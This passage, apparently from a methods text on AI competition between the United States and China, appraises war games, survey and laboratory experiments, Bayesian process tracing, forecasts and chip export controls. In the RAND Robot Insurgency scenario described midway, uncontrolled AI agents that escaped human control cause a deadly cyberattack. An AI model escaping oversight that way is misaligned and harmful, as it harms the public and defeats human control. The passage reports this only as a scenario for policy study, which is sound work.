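Researchers use formal models to work out what perfectly rational states would do. To study what people would do, they can run simulation games, in which participants act out an invented AI race, or survey experiments, in which different groups read different descriptions of the race and researchers compare their answers. Both methods produce observations that are missing from the historical record. For example, researchers can run the same crisis ten times, or give half of a sample a frightening story about China and the other half no story.

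A study is an experiment if it gives the story to a randomly chosen half of the participants. Random assignment should make the two groups alike in other ways, so the story is the likely cause of any large difference in their answers. Most simulation games don't use random assignment.

### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the future of AI. It began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and became a more structured tabletop game in 2019. Teams play governments, such as the United States and China, and companies, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. They set policies, make deals and invest in research as they all try to build AI powerful enough to transform society. Facilitators run the game and work out what follows from the teams' decisions.

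An independent interviewer asked the three lead facilitators what they had learned from 43 games between 2020 and 2024. They reported that races made the game world less stable and that avoiding catastrophe depended on international cooperation. They also said that companies' interests were hard to reconcile with those of governments, and that AI could change the world very quickly.

These lessons may be right, but the games can't show that racing caused the instability, because there was no comparison group of games without a race. The teams all pursued the same technology because the rules gave them that goal. Similarly, Monopoly usually ends with one player owning nearly everything because of its rules, so that outcome is poor evidence about real property markets.

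The lessons also depend on the facilitators' memories. An outside interviewer reduces the risk that one person's view will dominate, but people tend to remember the games that ended in disaster. A written log of every game would be better evidence, especially if someone who didn't know what the facilitators expected sorted the outcomes. To test whether cooperation helps, the facilitators could start a random half of the games with an inspection treaty in force.

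### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are shorter, at two hours each. Ten to 16 people play senior American officials who must advise the president on a two-stage crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and notetakers record the discussion. In October 2025 Girven, who works on the exercises, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios over the previous year. The number of simulations is now in the hundreds, according to the web page of RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*.

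*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes Two Moonshots, the scenario closest to an AI race, which had been run six times. In the scenario, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then claims to have reached AGI and asks for government support. Players who thought AGI would give the first country to reach it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

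RAND wrote the Chinese programme into the script, so the exercise is not evidence that one exists. It also doesn't show that belief in a lasting advantage makes people aggressive, since people who already distrust China may be more likely both to hold that belief and to favour a tough response. But players given the same intelligence gave opposite advice, so better information about China's plans would not be enough to settle the policy argument between people like Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks.

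In another report in the series, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. A cyberattack of unknown origin takes over vehicles, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Players said that if China was responsible, the attack was an act of war, and the United States should act to forestall Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If an AI agent had escaped human control, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. They saw that they could hardly do both, and called for better ways to trace an attack. In the second stage, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

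One of the four groups consisted of 11 current or former government officials, while another had one official and 11 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Analysts filled 33 of the 50 places across the four runs. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs, so a difference between two groups' results could come from the players or from the changes. The exercises are more useful for finding gaps in a government's plans, which is their main purpose, than for predicting what a government would do.

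Many recent exercises have little to do with rivalry between states. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report on ten exercises, with 119 participants, about the accidental release of a virus designed by AI. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* draws on a full-day exercise that the Canadian think tank held with Canada's government in spring 2025, and urges governments to prepare at once for the most dangerous scenarios.

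RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes an exercise that does include a competitor. In each of three sessions, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members whose government had backed an AI model that criminals were exploiting. The officials had some power over that model, but lost their leverage when an equally capable model with few safeguards became available for anyone to download. This is a useful warning about rules that cover only one supplier. But the organisers chose to make the rival model equally good, so the exercise can't show how likely a rival is to match the original.

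### Survey experiments in the United States

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial intelligence*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of their report, describes an experiment on arguments about an arms race. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more, and the others each read one of three short news articles:

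- The nationalist article argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- The war-risk article warned that the race could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The common-humanity article gave the same warning, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Zhang and Dafoe then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI even if this made the arms race worse, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, so people's views on cooperation barely predicted their views on military investment.

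Only the war-risk article had a clear effect. The chapter reports that it reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent, which need not mean that 27 per cent of people changed sides. The common-humanity article gave the same warning but, oddly, had no such effect. The quotations or the speakers may explain the difference, or it may be due to chance. Testing three articles on two questions gave six chances to find an effect. If none of the articles had worked and the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5 per cent level would still have been about 26 per cent.

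The design also can't measure the effect of hearing that there is a race, because the control group had heard it too. The nationalist article may have had little effect because everyone already knew its main premise. A better control group would read about American investment in AI with no mention of China.

More recent polls give a baseline but don't test the effect of a message. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 per cent of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI, and another 34 per cent thought it somewhat important. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports stronger support for leadership. But in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) reports that most of 2,702 registered voters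 preferred stricter regulation even if China might take the lead. People can want their country to lead and still want strict rules more, so politicians can cite polls in support of either policy.

Gallup found that Americans' support for developing AI weapons depended on other countries developing them first. This finding is more relevant to the claim that states react to each other, but it concerns what people say they would support, and governments may act differently.

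In the Pew poll, 36 per cent of Americans thought China was ahead in AI and 12 per cent thought the United States was, although the strongest public models are American. Researchers could tell a random half of a sample how the two countries' models compare, then ask everyone about military spending and safety rules. If the informed group wanted less spending or stricter rules, that would be evidence that fear of falling behind affects public support for racing.

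### Chinese respondents

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,036 in China and 2,012 in the United States. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two proposals whose features vary at random. Each proposal put innovation or safety first, gave authority to governments or companies, and worked at the national or international level.

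Across the seven countries, putting safety first raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points, from roughly 44 to 56 per cent. This was about four times the effect of either of the other features. Americans clearly preferred safety. The Chinese estimate also favoured safety but was not statistically significant (p = 0.072), meaning that a result at least this large would appear about 7 per cent of the time if Chinese respondents had no preference. This result is too weak to establish that they prefer safety, but it gives no evidence that they prefer innovation.

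Chinese respondents preferred national regulation to international regulation, Americans had no clear preference, and people in the other five countries preferred international regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that the two leading AI powers are protecting their position. That may be right, but the survey could randomise only the features of the proposals and not a country's place in the AI competition, so respondents in China and the United States could differ from the others for many other reasons. Some Chinese respondents may also be reluctant to criticise their government in a survey, which could inflate their stated support for government control.

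The experiment varied the rules for AI but not the description of the competition. No published experiment seems to compare Chinese respondents who read a story about an American race to AGI with others who read something neutral. This is a large gap, because the theory of a race depends on people on both sides responding to news about the other.

### Racing for payment

People in laboratory games can earn or lose money by their choices, whereas survey respondents lose nothing if their advice is bad. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people raced online in pairs as rival AI companies. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further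 round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

Players who won or tied could then suffer a setback. The chance of one rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the version of the game. For example, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds of the 60 per cent version would face a 30 per cent chance.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before collecting the data, and both failed. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent. Their willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe either.

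The clearest other pattern the researchers found was that players tended to copy their opponent. In the full statistical models, when a player was level with their opponent and had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 1.8 or 1.9, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 65 per cent.

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title, about falling behind, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was barely significant in one full model (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). The estimates point the other way for players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, who were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again if they were ahead. These results only modestly support the idea, from *Safety Not Guaranteed*,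 that a laggard who still has a chance is especially dangerous. The researchers looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed, so someone should repeat the experiment with the patterns registered as predictions in advance.

Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure. But everyone in their experiment had a rival, so the results can't show how much competition adds to unsafe behaviour. To measure that, some people would have to play alone for similar rewards. The researchers could also have let a computer choose the opponent's moves at random, to separate copying from other reasons why two players might behave alike. A setback in the experiment hurt only the player who took the risk, while in most theories of an AI race, a disaster would also hurt the rival.

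### Language models in the role of leaders

Having language models play leaders is much cheaper than having people do it. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) gave an OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, five invented crises based on recent wars and asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing it was to order an intervention. Chupilkin varied seven details, such as the odds of victory and the expected number of deaths, in all 128 combinations for each crisis. Running every version 100 times produced 64,000 answers, far more than researchers could get from generals or ministers.

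The average answer was about 35. High domestic support raised it by about 26 points and a high chance of victory by about 23, while large numbers of civilian or military deaths lowered it by much less. Expected harms affected the model's answers more when domestic support and the chance of victory were high. Chupilkin notes that people are usually thought to worry less about such harms when they have support at home, so the model may be a poor stand-in for a human leader.

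Other models gave very different averages, from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That 37-point gap is larger than the effect of any detail in the crises, so a researcher's choice of model could affect the results more than the situation they wanted to study. These models are now old, and newer ones may answer differently. Running a model 100 times estimates its average answer more precisely, but it isn't equivalent to surveying 100 leaders.

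In *Red Kraken*, a war game from the Washington think tank CSIS, an AI agent played China. It disrupted the contractors who supply the American military, then attacked undefended software for planning deliveries and corrupted the data that the Americans used to make decisions. An American planner could learn from this where the supply system is weak, but the game is not good evidence that a Chinese commander would choose the same targets. Language models are also trained on a lot of writing about arms races, so if one races when it plays China, it may be repeating a theory rather than providing an independent test of it.

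Models are probably most useful before a study with people. Researchers could run a draft scenario hundreds of times to find confusing instructions or a detail that decides every outcome, then fix them before asking busy officials to play.

### A checklist for judging games and experiments

- **Did chance decide who got which version?** If players chose their own roles or came with different beliefs, those beliefs may explain what they did.
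- **What did the comparison group get?** To measure the effect of a race, researchers need a group without one. They also need to count correctly. Twelve people who discuss a crisis together produce one group decision, not twelve independent ones.
- **What could the players lose?** A small payment makes people think harder, but it is a long way from the fear of losing a war or an election. Officials who play in front of colleagues may also be more careful than they would be in private.
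- **Do the players resemble the people who would decide?** Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high incomes and professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than others did. Public samples may therefore overstate how cautious leaders would be, though most well-paid professionals are not leaders either.
- **Did the script contain the answer?** A scenario in which China starts a crash programme can be used to study how Americans respond, but not whether China would start one.

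RAND could run a study that does well on most of these points. Half of the groups, chosen at random, would receive an intelligence report that China had started a crash programme for AGI. The other half would receive a report that China was concentrating on AI in factories and hospitals, with everything else kept the same. Each group would then decide whether to recommend an American crash programme. Suppose that 70 per cent of the groups with the first report would recommend one, compared with 30 per cent of the others. Under the same statistical standards as in the calculation for arms races and war, RAND would need about 24 groups for each report. RAND has already run hundreds of simulations, so it could manage another 48. The players would still not be risking a real war, but the result would be direct evidence on whether news of a rival's crash programme makes experienced officials want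 to speed up.

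## Weighing rival theories against the same evidence

For now, an analyst has to judge theories of AI competition on a handful of facts, such as a plan, a budget request and a few officials' remarks. Most facts fit more than one theory. China's new data centres, for example, could be for a race to AGI, for wider use of AI in business, or for the army. To learn anything from a fact, the analyst has to compare how well it fits each theory.

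### Predictions before facts

The comparison below uses three theories. In an AGI race, the AI policies of both governments are mainly attempts to reach AGI first. In an adoption contest, they are mainly attempts to spread AI through the economy faster than the rival does. In a security dilemma, they are mainly reactions to fear of the rival's military AI. Because each definition says "mainly", only one of the three can be true at a time. The next step is to write down the observable implications of each theory, for example:

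| What an analyst might see | AGI race | Adoption contest | Security dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government makes companies pool their chips to train one model | Likely | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| Leading companies keep giving away their best models | Unlikely | Likely | Possible |
| An army changes its plans after news of a rival's AI weapon | Possible | Unlikely | Likely |
| Both countries build more data centres | Likely | Likely | Likely |

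The last row can't help anyone choose between the theories, however many data centres there are.

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera warns in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) against circular predictions, such as "if China is racing, we will see China race". A good theory is also falsifiable, meaning its supporters can describe evidence that would count against it, even if nobody can collect it yet. Agreeing on predictions in advance prevents arguments later. Scholars still dispute whether the end of the Cold War contradicted realism, a family of theories about how states compete for power and security, partly because they disagree about what realism predicted.

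### Four kinds of test

Van Evera sorts tests by how certain and how unique their predictions are. A prediction is certain if it must come true for the theory to be true, and unique if no other known theory makes it.

A **hoop test** uses a prediction that is certain but not unique. A murder suspect who was out of the state on the day of the murder is innocent, but being in the state does not prove guilt. Suppose someone claims that the success of ChatGPT led the Biden administration to restrict chip exports in October 2022. ChatGPT came out the following month, so the claim is false. If ChatGPT had come out in September, the claim would have survived, but with little support, because many other things happened before the restrictions.

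A **smoking-gun test** uses a prediction that is unique but not certain. A leaked order from China's State Council telling companies to build AGI before the Americans do would be strong evidence of a race. Failing to find one would prove little, since few such orders leak. Even a smoking gun may have another explanation. In the 1960s, historians uncovered a December 1912 meeting at which Kaiser Wilhelm II talked of war with his military leaders. Some saw this as proof that Germany's elite had plotted a major war, while critics replied that the Kaiser often said things he didn't mean.

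A **doubly decisive test** uses a prediction that is both certain and unique, so either result settles the matter, as when a security camera films the faces of bank robbers. Suppose an army doubles its order for autonomous drones a week after a rival shows off a similar model, and full minutes of the decision survive. If the minutes show that officials raised the order because of the rival's drone, that comes close to proving a reaction. If they show that officials had chosen the larger order a month earlier, the army wasn't reacting to that drone. Such records rarely become public in time to be useful.

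Most evidence about AI competition is only a **straw in the wind**, neither certain nor unique. The head of a Chinese company might be a little more likely to talk about building AGI if the government were racing towards it, but many executives do so without government encouragement.

In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) shows that the same clue can count as a different kind of evidence depending on what the investigator assumes. In the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", one suspect seems too timid to have struck a savage blow. An investigator who thinks timid people never do such things would rule him out, but one who thinks they rarely do would keep him on the list. The absence of AGI from China's AI+ Initiative is a similar clue. It almost rules out a sprint to AGI if the government would have had to tell the provinces about one, but it is only weak evidence, a "straw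 in the wind", if the government could have kept its aim secret. To go further, the two sides need to say how likely they think secrecy is.

### How far evidence should change a belief

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much new evidence should change someone's confidence in a theory. It requires a prior, which is the person's confidence before seeing the evidence, and a likelihood for each theory, which is the probability of the evidence if that theory is true.

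In *Process Tracing with Bayes*, Bennett (2014) gives the example of an investigator who starts out 40 per cent confident in a theory. A piece of evidence has a 20 per cent chance of turning up if the theory is true and a 5 per cent chance if it is false. In 1,000 such cases, the theory would be true in 400, and the evidence would turn up in 80 of those. The theory would be false in the other 600, and the evidence would turn up in 30 of those. Finding the evidence should therefore raise the investigator's confidence to 80/110, or about 73 per cent. Looking for it and not finding it should lower that confidence from 40 to about 36 per cent.

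The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the evidence is under one theory than under another. Here it is 20/5, or 4. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so odds of 2 to 3 become 8 to 3, a probability of 73 per cent, as before. If the ratio is 1, the odds stay the same.

The rule can also expose an overreaction. An analyst who was 40 per cent sure that China was racing and became 95 per cent sure after reading one memo has treated the memo as about 28 times as likely if China is racing as if it isn't. If 28 seems too high, the analyst has become too confident.

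With invented likelihoods and a prior of 50 per cent, the four tests look like this:

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the theory is true | Chance if it is false | Confidence if found | Confidence if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 2% | 91% | 45% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| Straw in the wind | 55% | 45% | 55% | 45% |

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, would drop the four categories because the strength of evidence is a matter of degree, which the likelihoods already express. That is right in principle, but the category names still help in deciding what evidence to look for.

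Fairfield and Charman also object to comparing a theory with the bare possibility that it is false. If a suspect's glove is found at a murder scene, its strength as a clue depends on who else could have done it. A stranger would be unlikely to have the glove, but a bitter former spouse could have planted it. Similarly, "China is not racing to AGI" is too vague to predict anything, so an analyst has to say what China is doing instead.

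### Three theories and two facts

An analyst might start out equally confident in the AGI race, adoption contest and security dilemma theories, then consider two facts: the AI+ Initiative omits AGI, and in 2026 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its office for autonomous warfare.

Fairfield and Charman advise imagining the world in which each theory is true and asking how surprising a fact would be there. A civilian plan that omits AGI would be unsurprising in an adoption contest (probability 0.9) and moderately surprising in an AGI race (0.3). In a security dilemma, the omission would be slightly more likely than not (0.6).

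The weapons request makes most sense if the Pentagon fears a faster enemy (0.6). In an AGI race, the government might want machines for an AGI to command, or it might prefer to spend the money on data centres (0.5). In an adoption contest, such a large request would be odd (0.2). The numbers are illustrative, unmeasured probabilities of seeing the request under each theory.

Since the priors are equal, each theory's share of the final confidence is its product divided by the sum of the products, 0.69:

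| Theory | AI+ omits AGI | Weapons request | Product | Final confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI race | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 22% |
| Adoption contest | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 26% |
| Security dilemma | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 52% |

Based on the Chinese plan alone, the adoption contest would be the leading theory at 50 per cent, but it explains the American request badly. Once both facts are considered, the security dilemma leads because it makes neither very surprising. The order of the facts doesn't affect the result.

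A critic might object that a government racing to AGI would hide its aim. If such a government would leave AGI out of its plan 90 per cent of the time when racing secretly and 10 per cent when racing openly, the likelihood of 0.3 implies a one-in-four chance that it would choose secrecy. If the critic puts that chance at three in four, the likelihood rises to 0.7, and the final probabilities are about 39 per cent for the AGI race, 20 for the adoption contest and 40 for the security dilemma.

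The AGI race theory is now almost as plausible as the security dilemma theory, although the evidence has not changed. The two sides can examine how often governments hide their crash programmes instead of arguing about the plan. The United States kept the Manhattan Project secret, for example, but ran Apollo publicly.

With the critic's number, the omission of AGI by itself would lower confidence in the security dilemma from 33 to 27 per cent, even though the omission is more likely than not if that theory is true. As Bennett points out, evidence that fits a theory can count against it if it fits the rivals better.

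The weapons request is just as open to challenge. A government that cared mainly about the economy could still order drones because of the war in Ukraine. Raising the adoption theory's likelihood from 0.2 to 0.4, with the other numbers as in the table, gives 17 per cent for the AGI race and 41 per cent each for the adoption theory and the security dilemma. The security dilemma's lead therefore depends on a likelihood that a reasonable person could set differently.

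Neither fact is strong evidence. Fairfield and Charman suggest treating evidence as decisive when the likelihood ratio is around 1,000, and the largest ratio in this example is 3. Some scholars think putting numbers on such judgements creates false precision. An analyst who shares that worry can use ranges, as Kempkey and colleagues do with a British intelligence scale on which "likely" means roughly 55 to 75 per cent. But refusing to use numbers doesn't remove the assumptions. Anyone who says that the AI+ Initiative "strongly suggests" China isn't racing is assuming that a racing government would probably have mentioned AGI.

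### Dependent facts and missing theories

An analyst can multiply the likelihoods of two facts only if, assuming a given theory is true, neither fact makes the other more or less likely. Suppose the analyst adds China's latest Five-Year Plan, which has only one cautious phrase about AGI. Using 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6 again would cut the AGI race from 22 to 11 per cent. But the two plans come from the same government, and anyone who has read the first will expect the second to be similar. More sensible likelihoods for the second plan, given the first, might be 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9, which would cut the AGI race only to 20 per cent. Ten newspaper articles that repeat one official's remark are not independent evidence either.

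When the evidence is a remark, Fairfield and Charman also recommend treating it as "this person said X" rather than as X itself. Suppose Altman was 50 per cent likely to make his remark about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" if the project existed, and 40 per cent likely if it didn't. An official who had thought the project 50 per cent likely to exist should then have raised that estimate to only 56 per cent.

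The three theories may also overlap. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, discuss whether greed or grievance causes rebellions. They advise against testing the vague claim that "both matter" and offer more precise alternatives, such as that greedy leaders exploit their followers' grievances, so that a rebellion needs both.

An analyst of AI could similarly add a theory in which armies are in a security dilemma while civilian ministries compete over adoption. Suppose that under this theory the omission of AGI has a probability of 0.8 and the weapons request 0.6. If all four theories start with equal priors, the new one becomes the most probable at 41 per cent, and the simple security dilemma falls to 31 per cent. But a theory with more parts can fit more facts, so Bennett and colleagues advise testing simple theories first and adding complicated ones only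 if they are needed to explain the evidence.

The example also assumes that both governments have the same main aim. Washington could be racing to AGI while Beijing concentrates on adoption, and none of the three theories allows for that. The example also leaves out the role of companies and domestic politics. The analyst's 52 per cent confidence in the security dilemma therefore depends on the assumption that one of the three theories is true.

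Some theories missing from a comparison need different evidence. Späth (2026) argues in *The Great AI Game* that there are two contests: the United States and China compete to have the best models, while every other state has to choose whom to depend on and on what terms. Facts about the United States and China can't test the claim about other states. That would take evidence from a state like Austria or Brazil, for example on whether it does better by training its own leading model or by adapting one that others have built.

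An analyst who thinks of a new theory partway through has to start again, setting new priors and estimating how likely each fact already considered would be if the new theory were true. A fact that favoured the adoption contest over the AGI race might also favour the new theory over the adoption contest.

### Scoring old predictions

Dated predictions are a useful second test because the people who made them couldn't adjust them to fit the outcome. The best-known prediction about AI competition is that China would catch up with the United States by 2020, overtake it by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) attributes it to Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company. AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race* quotes him without the context.

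The transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), shows that Schmidt was summarising China's new AI plan. He exaggerated the plan, which aimed for China to lead the world by 2025 only in some technologies. When someone in the audience asked about the next five years, he expected the American lead to continue, with the two countries "possibly" at about the same level by the end. Those five years ended in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. No Chinese company had an equivalent product then, so China had not reached parity on leading models.

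"Possibly" makes Schmidt's forecast hard to score. If he had given a probability, one could score it by squaring the difference between it and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If parity didn't happen, a forecast of 80 per cent would score 0.64 and a forecast of 30 per cent would score 0.09.

Whether the forecast for 2025 was right depends on the measure. According to Fortune (2026), a Stanford report counted 50 top models from the United States and 30 from China, but China received 20.6 per cent of AI citations in 2024, compared with 12.6 per cent for the United States. China also installed almost nine times as many industrial robots, though that partly reflects how much it manufactures. Since "better than us" was right about citations but wrong about models, a fair forecast has to specify its measure in advance.

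A missed date weakens the idea that Chinese plans are a reliable guide to what China will achieve, but it is weak evidence about whether AI will decide the balance of power. Supporters could also say that the warning worked. A report on Military.com, *Google Exec* (2017), presented the forecast as what would happen if America didn't change its mindset. The United States responded with a national commission on AI, which Schmidt chaired, and later with chip controls. To use this defence, supporters would have to show that the response slowed China down.

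Supporters of chip controls made their own prediction. In 2024 Schmidt said the United States was two to three years ahead of China, and Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI* lists chip shortages and sanctions among China's difficulties. He expected the lead to "continue for a while", according to CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition*. That November he said at Harvard that experts had expected hardware limits to hold China back and that "it worked for a while", as Mao and Patel (2024) report in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Says U.S. Trails China in AI Development*.

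The best Chinese models are now some months behind, so Schmidt was too confident in the spring and too gloomy in the autumn. His spring error weakens the claim that chip controls would keep China years behind. To refute the weaker claim that China would be even closer without them, we would need evidence about what Chinese companies could have built with more chips.

In *AI Superpowers* (2018), Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, argued that AI had moved from an age of discovery to an age of implementation, which would suit China's entrepreneurs and plentiful data. In self-driving cars and other autonomous machines, he rated the United States ahead by 90 to 10 and expected the two countries to be level in five years. Both had driverless taxis by 2023, so he may have been about right, but he never defined what the numbers measured. His claim that the age of discovery was over held up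 less well, because ChatGPT and its successors depended on new research. This weakens Lee's version of the adoption theory more than Ding's, which is about how a country's engineers spread a technology over decades.

Aschenbrenner, who expects superintelligence to be decisive, predicted in 2024 that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. It is too early to judge this prediction. If no such project exists by the end of 2028, that will count against the claim that governments take over once AGI is close, unless AGI itself is late. But it will not show that the first state to reach superintelligence would fail to dominate.

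Some predictions can never be tested because the conditions they depend on are never met. AI Now's timeline includes a 2021 letter in which twelve former security officials warned that antitrust law would make China more competitive. Congress didn't pass the main antitrust bills, so the warning was never tested and shouldn't count in favour of the officials' theory, even though the United States has stayed ahead in leading models.

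### Mistakes that protect a theory

The most common mistake is to count only the facts that fit a theory. Someone who believes in an AGI race can list China's data centres, engineering graduates and drones, but these are all about as likely in an adoption contest or a security dilemma, so even a hundred such facts would add nothing. Weak evidence can add up if it favours one theory over another. Five independent facts that are each 1.5 times as likely under one theory as under its rival have a combined likelihood ratio of about 7.6, enough to raise confidence in that theory from 50 to 88 per cent. If all five come from one source, they may be worth no more than a single fact, which would raise confidence only to 60 per cent.

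People also change a theory after it fails. A believer might first say that China is racing openly, then that it is racing secretly, and then that it will race as soon as its leaders understand AGI. Van Evera compares theories that can fit any event to religious explanations in which good fortune is God's reward and misfortune is a punishment or a test of faith.

Revising a theory can still be reasonable. Van Evera allows researchers to replace a mistaken step or limit the conditions under which a theory applies. *Process tracing briefing*, from the British education charity TASO, draws on work by Bennett and Jeffrey Checkel to add that the bigger the change, the more important it is to find and test new implications. Someone who now says that China is racing in secret should expect to find large numbers of chips that no company's known projects can account for, unexplained demand for electricity,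 and leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing. If none of these turns up, the revised theory is doubtful too.

If a theory applies only once Chinese leaders understand AGI, their inaction so far doesn't by itself prove it wrong. But the theory has to include a way to tell when they understand AGI, because otherwise nothing China does could count against it.

Another mistake is to interpret missing evidence without considering whether someone had reason to hide it. Van Evera describes a dispute about whether American leaders conspired to start the 1898 war with Spain in order to seize the Philippines. Their diaries, letters and official papers don't mention a plot. Some historians conclude that there wasn't one, while others reply that good conspirators leave no records.

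How much a failed search should lower an analyst's confidence that a programme exists depends on how likely the search was to find one. Suppose that the analyst starts out 50 per cent confident and that the search never raises a false alarm. If the search would find a real programme 90 per cent of the time, as it might with public subsidies for AI in factories, finding nothing should lower the analyst's confidence to 9 per cent. If it would find one only 20 per cent of the time, as with a small classified laboratory, confidence should fall only to 44 per cent. A crash programme for AGI, which a government could hide only in part, would lie in between.

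## Judging a theory's policy prescriptions

An analyst may have to advise a minister while only 52 per cent confident in the leading theory. Even full confidence would not be enough, because a theory about how states behave supports a policy only when combined with other premises, which advocates often leave out. For example, someone who expects AGI to decide the contest may conclude that the United States should deny China advanced chips. That is good advice only if China cannot make, rent or smuggle enough chips before AGI arrives.

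Five questions help find such premises. Does the policy follow from the theory, or does the theory support a different policy equally well? What else has to be true? Can the government carry the policy out? What would the policy do if the theory were wrong? Can the government undo the policy and its effects on the rival? Chip export controls are the best place to start, because the United States has imposed, tightened and loosened them since 2022, and researchers have measured some of the results.

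### Four years of chip controls

When American officials designed the October 2022 export controls, they had in mind "scaling laws," the observation that AI models improve when developers train them with more computing power. If the pattern held, a country without the best chips would struggle to train the best models. Japan and the Netherlands soon restricted exports of their own chipmaking tools, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips, and that the number could rise to millions by 2030.

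Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were almost the same as its restricted chips but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. The US government banned these too in 2023 (*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, 2026). Nvidia then designed the weaker H20 for China. In 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20, then allowed it again after Nvidia lobbied. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), the remark so angered Chinese officials that they quickly told developers not to buy the chip.

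Much the same happened with the H200, a far more powerful chip. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers in exchange for a 25 per cent surcharge (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China*, 2025). Deliveries began only in August 2026, under import licences that China's government granted case by case (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the three months to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

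Chinese companies had also been renting American chips in data centres in countries such as Malaysia, and Washington meanwhile tried to stop this. In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule that requires such data centres to identify their end users and adds licensing requirements for chip sales to five countries where the department sees a high risk of diversion (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*).

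On 16 October 2026, China published its own draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through websites or apps, and exempts technology that is already public. The draft fits Rhodium Group's "snowball effect", but the commerce ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse, and the timing alone can't show that China was retaliating. Because of the exemption, the draft also doesn't suddenly end open releases, a step that would have suggested a race to AGI.

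### China's chip supply

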